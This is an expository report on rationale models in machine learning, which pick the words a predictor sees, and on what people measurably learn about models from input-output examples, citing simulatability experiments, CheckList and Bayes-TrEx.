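# Understanding machine learning models from input-output examples, and the case of rationale selectors

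## What a selector does, and what it means to understand one

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Its developers adjust a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs match the answers in a body of training cases, rather than writing rules for it. Even a small text model has millions of parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. People therefore often study a model through input-output examples, each of which shows one input and what the model, or a part of it, produced for that input. Reading examples requires no mathematics or access to the program's internals. How much people learn from them depends on which output they show, and people have learned little from them about the selector, the component that picks the words of a text on which the model then bases its prediction.

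The simplest case is a classifier, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used collection of 11,855 sentences from English film reviews, has five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. One of its sentences reads: "There are weird resonances between actor and role here, and they're not exactly flattering." If a classifier receives this sentence and returns "negative", the sentence and the label form one input-output example.

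A rationale model puts a step in between. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the work between two neural networks in sequence. The selector reads the whole text and marks every word with a 1 or a 0. The words with a 1 form the rationale. The predictor receives the rationale and nothing else, and outputs the label. (Lei and colleagues call the two parts generator and encoder; other papers write extractor for the selector and classifier for the predictor.)

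Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, trained such models on the film-review sentences. Their software splits the sentence above into 17 units, counting punctuation marks and "'re" as separate words. The mask, the list of ones and zeros, was 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0. The rationale was therefore "are weird resonances … exactly flattering", without the word "not", and the label was negative.

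In symbols, let x be the text, s the selector, h the mask and f the predictor. Then

h = s(x), and the predicted label is f(x ⊙ h).

The sign ⊙ stands for word-by-word multiplication. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies that vector by the word's entry in the mask, so an unselected word becomes a vector of zeros.

### Training without marked rationales

The training data contain texts and their labels. They contain no rationales: nobody tells the selector which words it ought to have picked. Lei and colleagues train both networks together to lower a single cost, which for a text x with true label y is

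cost(h) = loss(f(x ⊙ h), y) + λ₁ Σ hₜ + λ₂ Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|.

The first term measures how far the prediction falls from the true label. The second counts the selected words, five in the film sentence. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, four in the film sentence, and so favours whole phrases over scattered words. The developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Without the penalties, the selector could pass on the entire text, and the model would become an ordinary classifier. None of the terms measures whether a person would accept the chosen words as a reason, so a selector can do well by deciding the label itself and signalling it through its choice of words.

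A selector that picks words is hard to train by gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. The software works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the selector gives "weird" a score of 0.70 and picks every word that scores above 0.5. Raising the score to 0.71 doesn't change the mask, so the rationale and the loss stay the same too. The slope of the loss is zero, and the selector learns nothing. At the threshold the loss jumps, so it has no slope there. Letting the selector output probabilities and averaging the loss over all possible masks gives a smooth quantity, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. That makes 131,072 for the film sentence and more than 10⁴³ for a beer review of 145 words, the average length in the data that Lei and colleagues used.

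Their answer was to sample. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, where it goes by the names policy gradient and REINFORCE. Write p(h|x) for the probability that the selector gives to mask h, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the selector's parameters. Because ∇p = p · ∇log p, the slope of the average cost is itself an average:

∇ E[cost(h)] = E[cost(h) · ∇log p(h|x)].

A few random draws are enough to estimate an average. The software draws some masks, runs the predictor on each, and lowers the probability of each drawn mask in proportion to its loss, so that masks with lower loss become more likely relative to those with higher loss. This method doesn't need a slope through the choice of mask. However, it is noisy, because each loss covers a whole mask and does not show which of the five words helped. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues,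 2020) describes the resulting training as high in variance and very sensitive to its settings.

The other classic answer makes the choice gradual. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, let each entry of the mask take any value from 0 to 1. A word with the value 0.3 reaches the predictor at three tenths of its strength. A quarter of a word means nothing, but a quarter of a word's vector does: as Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, point out about a related method, the vector shrinks and keeps its direction, so the word loses influence without turning into a different word. This is continuous relaxation. In a plain version of it hardly any word would ever get a value of exactly zero, and nearly the whole text would seep through to the predictor. Bastings and colleagues get around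 this with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), then t = −0.1 + 1.2k, then h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The second step stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so some draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5, about 16 percent of draws are 0, about 21 percent are 1, and the rest fall in between. All the randomness comes from u, so the loss has a usable slope with respect to a and b. The expected number of selected words also has an exact formula, so developers can aim for a set share of the text instead of guessing at a penalty weight.

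Bastings and colleagues compared the two approaches on beer reviews by measuring the share of selected words that fell inside sentences annotators had linked to the aspect being rated. For a beer's look, the sampled selector of Lei and colleagues scored 96.3 percent and the relaxed one 98.1 percent. The gap was wider for palate, at 80.2 and 89.8 percent. Both selectors find the right part of a review, but because the annotations cover whole sentences, the figures don't measure whether a selector picked sensible words within them.

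Relaxation has since become the more common approach. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, describe Gumbel-softmax as the most common method in the field. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and passes them through a smooth function whose outputs lie close to 0 or 1. They also use the now standard length penalty, which penalizes the selector for choosing more or less than a preset share of words. Newer models build on pre-trained language models, which does not always help. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that replacing a small recurrent network with the language model BERT cut agreement with human-marked rationales from 44.9 to 32.0 on a 100-point scale. Their own design uses the early layers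 of one language model as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. Some newer selectors also choose units larger than words. Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, select passages from texts of up to nearly a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) applies the same idea to patches of pathology slides.

### What the design guarantees

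Researchers called these models interpretable by design because the predictor receives only the selected words. In an ordinary language network, the internal vector at one word's position can carry information from every other word, so Jain and colleagues warn that a heatmap over these positions may mislead about which words mattered. A rationale model removes the unselected words before the predictor processes anything, which guarantees that they contribute nothing to the prediction. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this guarantee "certification of exclusion", and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) still lists it as the framework's unique advantage. The guarantee holds even for a complex predictor, as long as the unselected words are removed first. Some recent related models no longer remove them.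 For example, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single network that classifies the full text and scores its words in the same pass.

The guarantee holds only for a given mask, so it is narrower than the phrase "interpretable by design" suggests. If we replace "role" with "character" in the film sentence and keep the mask fixed, the predictor's input stays the same, so the label cannot change. But the selector reads the whole sentence before it chooses the mask, and it may select different words when it reads "character" instead of "role".

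Jain and colleagues' method shows how little the guarantee depends on the selector. They train a first model on full texts, score each word by some measure of importance, keep the highest-scoring words, and train a separate predictor on those snippets alone. This avoids both sampling and relaxation. They say that the importance scores need not reflect how the first model reached its outputs. The snippets still count as a faithful explanation of the final label because the predictor saw no other text.

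For any output of a rationale model, we can ask separately why this rationale led to this label and why the selector picked this rationale. For the film sentence, the first question has a plausible answer, since "weird" is rarely praise, though "exactly flattering" on its own would suggest a positive label. The second question is harder to answer. "Not" reverses the sense of "flattering", and most people asked to mark the reasons for a negative verdict would surely include it, but the selector left it out and nothing in the rationale explains why.

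Zheng and colleagues hold that an explanation serves its purpose only if a person can answer both questions. They argue that the field already accepts that the predictor may be a black box, and that if the selector is one too, it is unclear which part of the model can be called interpretable. How much this objection matters depends on what the person wants. Knowing which words the predictor received may be enough for a reader checking one verdict, but a reader who wants to know how the model will treat the next review also needs to understand the selector.

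The answer to the second question may not lie in the text. Yu and colleagues give a toy case with two sentences, the first of which says more about the label. Suppose the selector starts by picking the second. The predictor then learns to read only that sentence and does badly when given the first. In their illustration, the loss is 2 when both networks use the second sentence and 1 when both use the first, but it rises to 10 if only the selector switches to the first and to 20 if only the predictor does. Neither network can reduce the loss by switching alone, so both keep using the second sentence. In such a model, the selector picks that sentence because of an accident early in training.

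### Understanding as prediction

Understanding a model needs a testable definition, and researchers in this field usually define it as the ability to predict the model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict what it does on new inputs. A person might predict a model well from a rule of thumb without knowing how it works, so Zheng and colleagues treat a grasp of a selector's input-output behaviour as necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. Failure to predict is therefore more informative than success, since someone who cannot say what a selector will do can hardly claim to understand it.

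Two tests apply this definition, and both go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person gets an input, usually with some explanation, and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output for one input and reasons about a change to that input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a different output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses this version. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because collecting creative edits from many people is slow. Their participants see the input, the output and a ready-made edited version of the input, and predict the output for the edited version. In the rest of this report, counterfactual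 simulation means Hase and Bansal's version. Hong and Roth, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), keep its logic but replace the person with a language model and the edited input with a different question about the same passage. They score an explanation by how much it raises the accuracy of the predictions.

In nearly all such tests, people predict a label or a short answer, but for a selector they have to predict a mask. The film-review classifier has five possible outputs, while the selector has 131,072 for the same sentence, or 6,188 if the person knows in advance that it will pick exactly five words. Common sense also helps less with masks. Anyone can see that the sentence is unfavourable, and a decent classifier is often right, so a person can predict many of its labels without knowing anything about the classifier. The training data contain no correct masks, so a person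 can't predict the selector's mask by assuming it will be correct. Being able to predict labels doesn't make someone able to predict masks either, because many different masks lead to the same label.

Forward simulation of a selector means marking the words it will pick in a new sentence. Counterfactual simulation means looking at the mask for the sentence with "role" and working out the mask for the sentence with "character". Zheng and colleagues gave their participants an easier task than either, which was to choose between two ready-made pairs of selections.

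## Why examples are a popular way to explain a model, and how they are chosen

Zheng and colleagues showed their participants examples of a selector's decisions because, they say, input-output examples are the most popular way to understand a model. They cite two papers, which show that some researchers work with examples but did not measure popularity, so the claim needs other evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) present CheckList, a method for testing language-processing models on large numbers of short examples. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues list lack of interpretability among the problems CheckList cannot directly address, although people who tried it said it taught them a lot about the model they were testing. In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) present a program that searches for inputs on which a model behaves in a chosen way. Three of the paper's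 four authors also wrote the rationale study.

### How popular examples are

Feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output, is the most popular of the methods that researchers call explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 users of explanation methods, most of them academics, what they had used in a recent project. Twenty-four named feature attribution. Nine named counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the output to change, and three named data attribution, which traces an output back to the training cases behind it. These last two methods work through examples. However, the published list of answers has no entry for reading inputs and outputs, so the survey doesn't show how many people do that.

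*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found a similar pattern in interviews with 15 specialists, of whom eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, two well-known attribution methods. Feature-based explanations are also more common in research. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people, and its overview lists about 35 papers under feature-based explanations, seven under example-based ones and four under counterfactual ones. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) still describes the field as focused mostly on features.

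People also use examples to judge language models without calling it explanation. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical users. 82 percent had judged a model by giving it their own prompts and reading the answers, which is called vibe-testing. Most often they tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side.

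In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products that use language models, and 12 of them also start with informal checks of this kind. One called the checks "irreplaceable", but only three could describe them with any clarity. A designer of a writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each answer sounded like a real person, and recorded a mark for it in a large spreadsheet. The paper also cites a study in which Microsoft teams spent 76.6 percent of their evaluation effort on manual testing.

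These figures suggest that examples are very common, and probably more common than any attribution method, since anyone who tries out a chatbot is using them. But the samples are small and partly self-selected, and most of these people wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a job rather than to understand how it behaves. None of the surveys asked about examples and attribution in the same question. The evidence therefore supports calling examples a popular way to explain a model, but calling them the most popular way is a plausible guess. The ranking also depends on what one counts, because an attribution for a single prediction normally comes with the input and output, so its reader sees an input-output example too.

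### Why examples appeal to people

CheckList doesn't require access to a model's parameters or training data, so Ribeiro and colleagues could test paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on the same sentences as two openly available models and compare the results.

An input-output example is also reliable, in the sense that it only records what the model did. Other explanations may be less reliable. Zheng and colleagues point to earlier work in which many explanation methods produced reasonable-looking results even for networks with random parameters.

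People can understand examples without technical vocabulary. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface for doctors that is built around examples because many other explanations require a knowledge of machine learning that doctors lack, and because people often solve a new problem by recalling similar past ones. Medical training in particular teaches doctors to reason from cases. But examples may feel natural without teaching people the right thing, so researchers have to measure separately what people learn from them.

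### Ways of choosing examples

A model of film reviews accepts far more inputs than anyone could read, so somebody has to choose which ones to show. The simplest method is to draw inputs at random, usually from the test set, which the developers kept out of training, and show the model's output for each. A random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary behaviour but seldom includes rare behaviour. Booth and colleagues searched 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for cases where their classifier gave two digits a probability of 40 to 60 percent each. They found 12. A random sample of ten images would include at least one of them only about 1.2 percent of the time.

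The software can sort the same collection by the model's probabilities to show typical and atypical cases. Images that the classifier assigns to a class with near certainty show what it treats as a clear member of that class. Images it rates near fifty-fifty between two classes show where it draws the border, and confident errors show where it goes badly wrong. Sorting can find only images that are already in the collection, and some apparent errors may be mistakes in the collection's labels. Booth and colleagues found 84 test digits on which the classifier confidently disagreed with the official label. They relabelled the images by hand and found that the official label was wrong for 60 of them.

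One way to explain a model's prediction is to show the training examples that most resemble the input. The interface in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* does this for a neural network that sorts single heartbeats from electrocardiograms into one normal and three irregular classes. One of the network's inner layers computes a list of numbers for each heartbeat, and the software treats that list as a position in space. It then shows the doctor which of the 81,123 training heartbeats are closest to the new one, along with their classes. Two curves that differ point by point can still be close together in this space if the network detects the same features in both. Neighbours from several classes suggest that the prediction is unreliable.

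The neighbours' classes come from the training data, not the model, so the neighbours are not strictly input-output examples. The method also lacks one of the main advantages of examples, because it needs both the training data and the network's inner layers.

Other methods look for the smallest edit that changes the output. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists one of them, DiCE, among the explanation methods in common use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle* (2025) lists only two ingredients for such a counterfactual explanation, one input and the trained model. In the simplest version, the software tries various edits, runs the model on each, and shows the original next to the smallest edit that changed the label. In a film review, for example, replacing "weird" with "pleasant" might change the label from negative to positive. The person is shown the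 new output, whereas in counterfactual simulation they would have to predict it. The hard part is deciding what counts as small. Deleting "not" changes one word and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning the same.

### Suites of targeted tests

With CheckList, the tester starts from a guess about what the model might get wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues arrange these guesses in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test:

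- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious right answer.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output one way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

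The tester can generate sentences from a template instead of writing each one. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields "I didn't love the food" and every other combination of the words on the tester's lists. The model labels each sentence, and the tester gets a failure rate and the sentences that failed. Google's sentiment service failed 76.4 percent of the cases in one negation test. In an invariance test with place names, its output changed noticeably for 20.8 percent of tweets. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Google's service failed 90.4 percent of the time, and the Microsoft and Amazon services failed every time.

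Ordinary test data can hide such faults. A version of BERT trained on film reviews was right on 91.5 percent of held-out review sentences containing a negation, but it failed on 84.8 percent of the sentences about the awful plane.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Participants working unaided found 2.2 faults worth fixing on average, while those given a list of abilities to test and the template tool found 6.2. The unaided group wrote about seven cases per test, compared with 198 with templates. They often missed a fault even when they were testing the right ability, because their cases varied too little.

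Passing a test is weaker evidence about a model than failing one. The commercial services correctly labelled "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that this only rules out unfairness severe enough to make them fail such a simple test.

Invariance tests suit selectors well because the tester doesn't need to know the right mask. The tester can change a word that should not matter and check whether the selector still picks the same words.

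### Searching for a behaviour with Bayes-TrEx

CheckList depends on testers to think of what to test, and sorting a test set finds only examples already in it. Booth and colleagues built Bayes-TrEx to find new inputs that produce a behaviour the user specifies.

The user states the behaviour as a target for the classifier's probabilities. For a classifier that distinguishes corgis from bread, the target might be a probability of 1 for corgi, or 0.5 for each. A program could alter any image until the probabilities matched the target, but the result would usually look unlike anything the classifier would receive in practice, so the user also supplies a distribution p(x), which specifies how likely each input x is. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders, Booth and colleagues wrote this distribution by hand. For the digits, they trained additional networks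 to turn random numbers into realistic images.

The program then has to find inputs that are both realistic and on target. Inputs that hit the target exactly are so rare that a random search would almost never land on one, so Bayes-TrEx also accepts near misses. Suppose the target is certainty in one class, and f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to that class. Each input then gets the weight

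w(x) = p(x) · exp(−(f(x) − 1)² / (2σ²)).

The number σ sets how far off target an input may be, and Booth and colleagues used 0.05. An input with f(x) = 0.95 then has 61 percent of the weight of an equally realistic input with f(x) = 1. The figure falls to 14 percent at 0.90 and 0.03 percent at 0.80.

The program draws inputs in proportion to these weights using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one input to the next in small random steps. For the drawn scenes, it shifts or recolours objects, redraws the scene and runs the classifier again. It always moves to the new scene if the weight is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. The program therefore accepts 22 percent of proposed moves from a scene at 0.95 to an equally realistic one at 0.90. Booth and colleagues stopped after 500 samples, which took about half an hour. The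 user then looks at the sampled scenes.

The same procedure can search for confident errors. Booth and colleagues removed all cubes from the distribution and searched for scenes that the classifier confidently labeled as containing one cube, so every scene that met the criterion had to be a mistake. In one scene, the classifier seemed to mistake a shiny red cylinder at the front for a cube. When they deleted the cylinder, the probability of a cube fell to 29 percent. Bayes-TrEx also found images for which a digit classifier was uncertain between two digits. These images covered 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, whereas the test set had only 12 such images, covering 10 pairs.

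If a search finds nothing, either no matching inputs exist or the program missed them. With a network that generated sharper digits, Bayes-TrEx rarely found images that made the classifier uncertain. To check whether the search had missed them, Booth and colleagues deliberately trained another classifier to give uncertain predictions. The search then succeeded for all ten pairs of digits they tried, so they concluded that the original classifier is seldom uncertain about sharp images. They still warn that a search that finds no bad results doesn't prove a model is free of defects.

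So far they have applied the method only to classifiers, leaving models whose outputs have many connected parts, such as translations, to future work. A selector's mask is also this kind of output, and it isn't obvious what behaviour the program should look for.

### From examples to a rule

All these methods give a person a finite set of cases, and the person has to work out a general rule from them. CheckList comes closest to providing a rule, since a failure rate describes a whole family of sentences, but the tester has to think of the family first.

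The scene with the red cylinder fits three different rules. The classifier may mistake shiny cylinders for cubes, or red cylinders, or any cylinder at the front. These rules give different predictions for a dull red cylinder at the back, and we can't tell from this scene which rule is right. More scenes would rule some of them out, and some teaching methods choose examples for that purpose. But many rules will fit any finite set of scenes, so what people expect the classifier to do with the next scene depends partly on which rules they already found plausible.

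## What people have been measured to learn from examples

After reading a few examples, a person usually has some idea of how the model will treat the next input. Researchers can test that idea by asking for predictions, but a high score may not show that the person learned much about the model. The film-review classifier that Hase and Bansal used in 2020 was right on 81 percent of test sentences, so people could have predicted most of its outputs just by judging the reviews correctly.

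Hase and Bansal removed this shortcut by choosing test inputs so that the model's true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives were equally common. Guessing the true label then matches the model's output half the time, no better than chance. To do better, a person has to know something about where the model goes wrong.

### Predicting the output for a new input

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In some tests, a model classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In others, a different model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, each with the true label and the model's output, and then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. In the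 counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited version of an input whose output they already knew. Software generated the edits at random, replacing words in the film reviews with others that had similar vectors. Hase and Bansal chose from these edits so that half changed the model's output.

Before they saw any explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output 62.7 percent of the time on film reviews and 70.7 percent on census records, with both tests pooled. When the same responses are grouped by test, accuracy is 69.7 percent for new inputs after 16 examples and 63.1 percent for edited inputs, with margins of error of six to eight points. Participants clearly did better than chance, but nobody made predictions without seeing examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the examples helped. People may also share some of a model's mistakes without having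 studied it, since a sentence that mixes praise with scorn can mislead both.

Participants then saw the same examples again with explanations added, and predicted the same outputs a second time. Hase and Bansal tried four explanation methods and a combination of all four, and found clear gains in only two cases. The attribution method LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 points. A prototype method, which shows the training case the model treats as most similar to the input, raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. The combination produced no clear gain in any test.

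Even these two gains are uncertain. The results cover 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about one of them would look significant by chance if no explanation had any effect. In the forward test, participants also read the 16 examples a second time, which may have helped them regardless of the explanations. But the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed real gains of a few points. Some participants also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples, so a test that let them look back might have given higher scores.

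One test item shows why an explanation of one output may not help predict the next. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and rated the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions were correct. One explanation method, Anchor, stated that the model almost always returns "positive" when the word "bittersweet" is present. That may be true, but it doesn't cover sentences without the word. The edited sentence is also hardly English. Hase and Bansal accept that no real review would read like this, but defend such items because a model will treat them in some way too.

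People do little better with a language model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an edited question. They were right 61.4 percent of the time, and 63.4 percent when they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The average hides large differences between kinds of edit:

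| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A quantifier, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A key term, to a synonym or broader term | 76% | 80% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Free rewriting by a language model (three models) | 46–58% | 47–58% |
| A reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |

The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. When the edited question was close to the original, many assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer, and they were usually right. When the edit reversed an assumption, as in "If there were no king of France but a president instead", they did worse than chance. This is consistent with people predicting the old answer when the model had changed it. People may therefore score well on lightly edited inputs because they habitually expect no change, which is why Hase and Bansal made half of their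 edits change the output.

People may also learn too little from a single answer to revise their expectations. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports surveys in which people saw how a model had answered one question and judged how it would do on another. For most pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change how people expected the model to do on the second.

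Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as stand-ins to make the predictions. *ConSim* (2025) presents these stand-ins as effective. But in the experiment with GPT-4, the stand-in gave the same yes-or-no answer as the human participants only about 60 percent of the time, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to test. The experiments with people are small and some are several years old, but they are still better evidence of what people learn.

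### Felt understanding and measured understanding

In the GPT-4 experiment, the explanations raised accuracy by two points and confidence by much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Other studies have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when the explanations consist of examples.

Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, asked people to imagine that they were buying a house with the help of a program that rated its value as high or low. For each house, the program could show the five most similar houses with the same rating and the five most similar with the opposite rating. The difficulty is to define "similar" in the way the model does. If the model looks only at living area, two houses of the same size are alike to it even if one is fifty years older. The method therefore fits a simple linear model to the program's behaviour around the house in question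 and uses its weights to compare houses. For a house z and a candidate t, the dissimilarity is

b(t) = D(wᵀt, wᵀz) · D(t, z),

where D is a distance and w is the list of weights. The first factor compares the two houses on the features that matter to the model near z. The second compares them on all features, because the weights hold only in the neighbourhood of z and a very different house may lie outside it.

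The 86 participants who passed the attention checks saw forty houses with the program's ratings. The ratings came with similar houses, a chart of feature importance, both, or no explanation. Participants reported how well they understood the rating, then predicted the program's rating of another, similar house. The prediction scores below appear to be out of ten.

| Explanation | "I understand how the prediction was made" (1 to 5) | Prediction score |
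|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

People shown similar houses felt they understood the program better, but the rise in their prediction score was too small to distinguish from chance. People shown the chart of feature importance also felt better informed, but they predicted significantly worse than with no explanation. Some participants said they couldn't tell from the chart how far a feature would have to change before the rating changed.

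Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy to reveal any benefit. The scores support this, since people without an explanation already did well and had little room to improve. They had also just seen an example, the rating of a similar house, and repeating that rating would often have been enough.

Four years later, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *PROTOTEX*. They built a classifier that decides whether a news sentence contains propaganda by comparing it with learned prototypes, each of which stands for a cluster of training sentences. To explain a decision, the classifier shows the training sentences closest to the five prototypes that influenced it most. Unlike many explanations, these sentences have a real connection to the decision. Participants saw 20 test sentences, half of which the classifier had got wrong, and tried to predict its decisions.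 They were right 50 percent of the time with the classifier's sentences and 43.3 percent with five random training sentences. Das and colleagues put chance at 40 percent, because participants could answer with two degrees of yes, two degrees of no, or "no idea".

Participants answered "no idea" in 23.3 percent of cases with random sentences, but in only 8 percent with the sentences the software chose. When they did make a prediction, they were right about 56 percent of the time with random sentences and 54 percent with the chosen ones. The chosen sentences had an advantage only because they made people more willing to answer. Das and colleagues didn't ask people how well they felt they understood the model, but willingness to answer is a reasonable sign of that feeling.

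Participants may have been judging the sentences rather than the model. They correctly predicted 57 percent of its decisions when it was right and 43 percent when it was wrong. In another part of the study, people with no examples recognised propaganda correctly 59 percent of the time. If participants had given their own opinion as the model's, they would have matched it about 59 percent of the time when it was right and at most 41 percent when it was wrong, which is close to the observed rates.

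Hase and Bansal looked for the same gap between ratings and accuracy in individual answers. Their participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings did not clearly predict which explanations would help. The combined explanation was among the best rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. When developers ask users whether a set of examples was helpful, the answers are therefore likely to reflect how the examples felt to read.

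### Finding the rule behind highlighted examples

A rationale is a kind of highlight, so it matters whether people can learn a model's rule from highlighted examples. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. The study used abstract curves so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Each curve was a random wiggle of 200 points with a bump added over 30 of them. Curves with an upward bump belonged to class A, and those with a downward bump to class B. The bump was hard to spot because the wiggle had peaks and valleys about the same size as the bump. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that had supposedly decided the classification.

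Baer and colleagues generated the curves and their classes without a real AI and presented the classes as an AI's decisions, so they knew the true rule and could control exactly how accurate the highlights were. For one group the band covered the bump completely, and for the others it was shifted so that 85, 70 or 55 percent of the band lay over the bump. Everyone completed 20 training trials, in which they predicted the class and then saw the AI's decision, followed by 20 test trials without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

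| Overlap of highlight and bump | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A moderate error in the highlights eliminated nearly all learning. At 70 percent overlap, participants still saw most of the bump, yet none got more than 75 percent of the test trials right. The experiment was inconclusive about whether the smaller error, at 85 percent overlap, affected learning.

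With perfect highlights, participants split into people who predicted well and people who stayed close to guessing. Only 23 of the 51 got at least 80 percent right, even though the rule takes one sentence to state, the band showed exactly where to look, and they had 20 examples with feedback. Part of the shortfall may be because the wiggle sometimes hid the bump and some online participants didn't try very hard. Some people also seem to have misread the format. When asked about the AI's rule, 23 of the 200 described only the coloured band, not the curve underneath.

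People who predicted well didn't always describe the rule correctly either. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern, and two reported none. The other 11 may have known more than they could put into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Or they may have picked up a habit that worked on these curves but would have failed on others. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

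Participants again overestimated their understanding. With perfect highlights, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, about twice the share who could name the rule. With the least accurate highlights, 37 percent agreed, although the group as a whole performed barely better than chance.

This experiment was easier than predicting a selector's behavior in one important respect. Participants were given the highlight and used it to predict the class, so they never had to predict where the highlight would fall on a new curve. Their difficulties arose in going from the highlight to the label.

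### Recognising a typical case and predicting a change

A selector is an inner component of a model, and the best results for explaining inner components by examples come from image networks. Such a network contains thousands of units, each of which produces a number, its activation, that rises when an image contains what the unit detects. Software can search a large collection of images for those that activate a given unit most. It can also make a synthetic image by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to maximize the activation. Supporters of synthetic images argue that these isolate what causes the unit to respond, whereas a photograph also contains many other things.

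Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared photographs with synthetic images as examples. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 92 percent of the time with photographs as examples and 82 percent with synthetic images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without examples they were right close to 50 percent of the time, so nearly all of their success above chance came from the examples, unlike in the tests with text.

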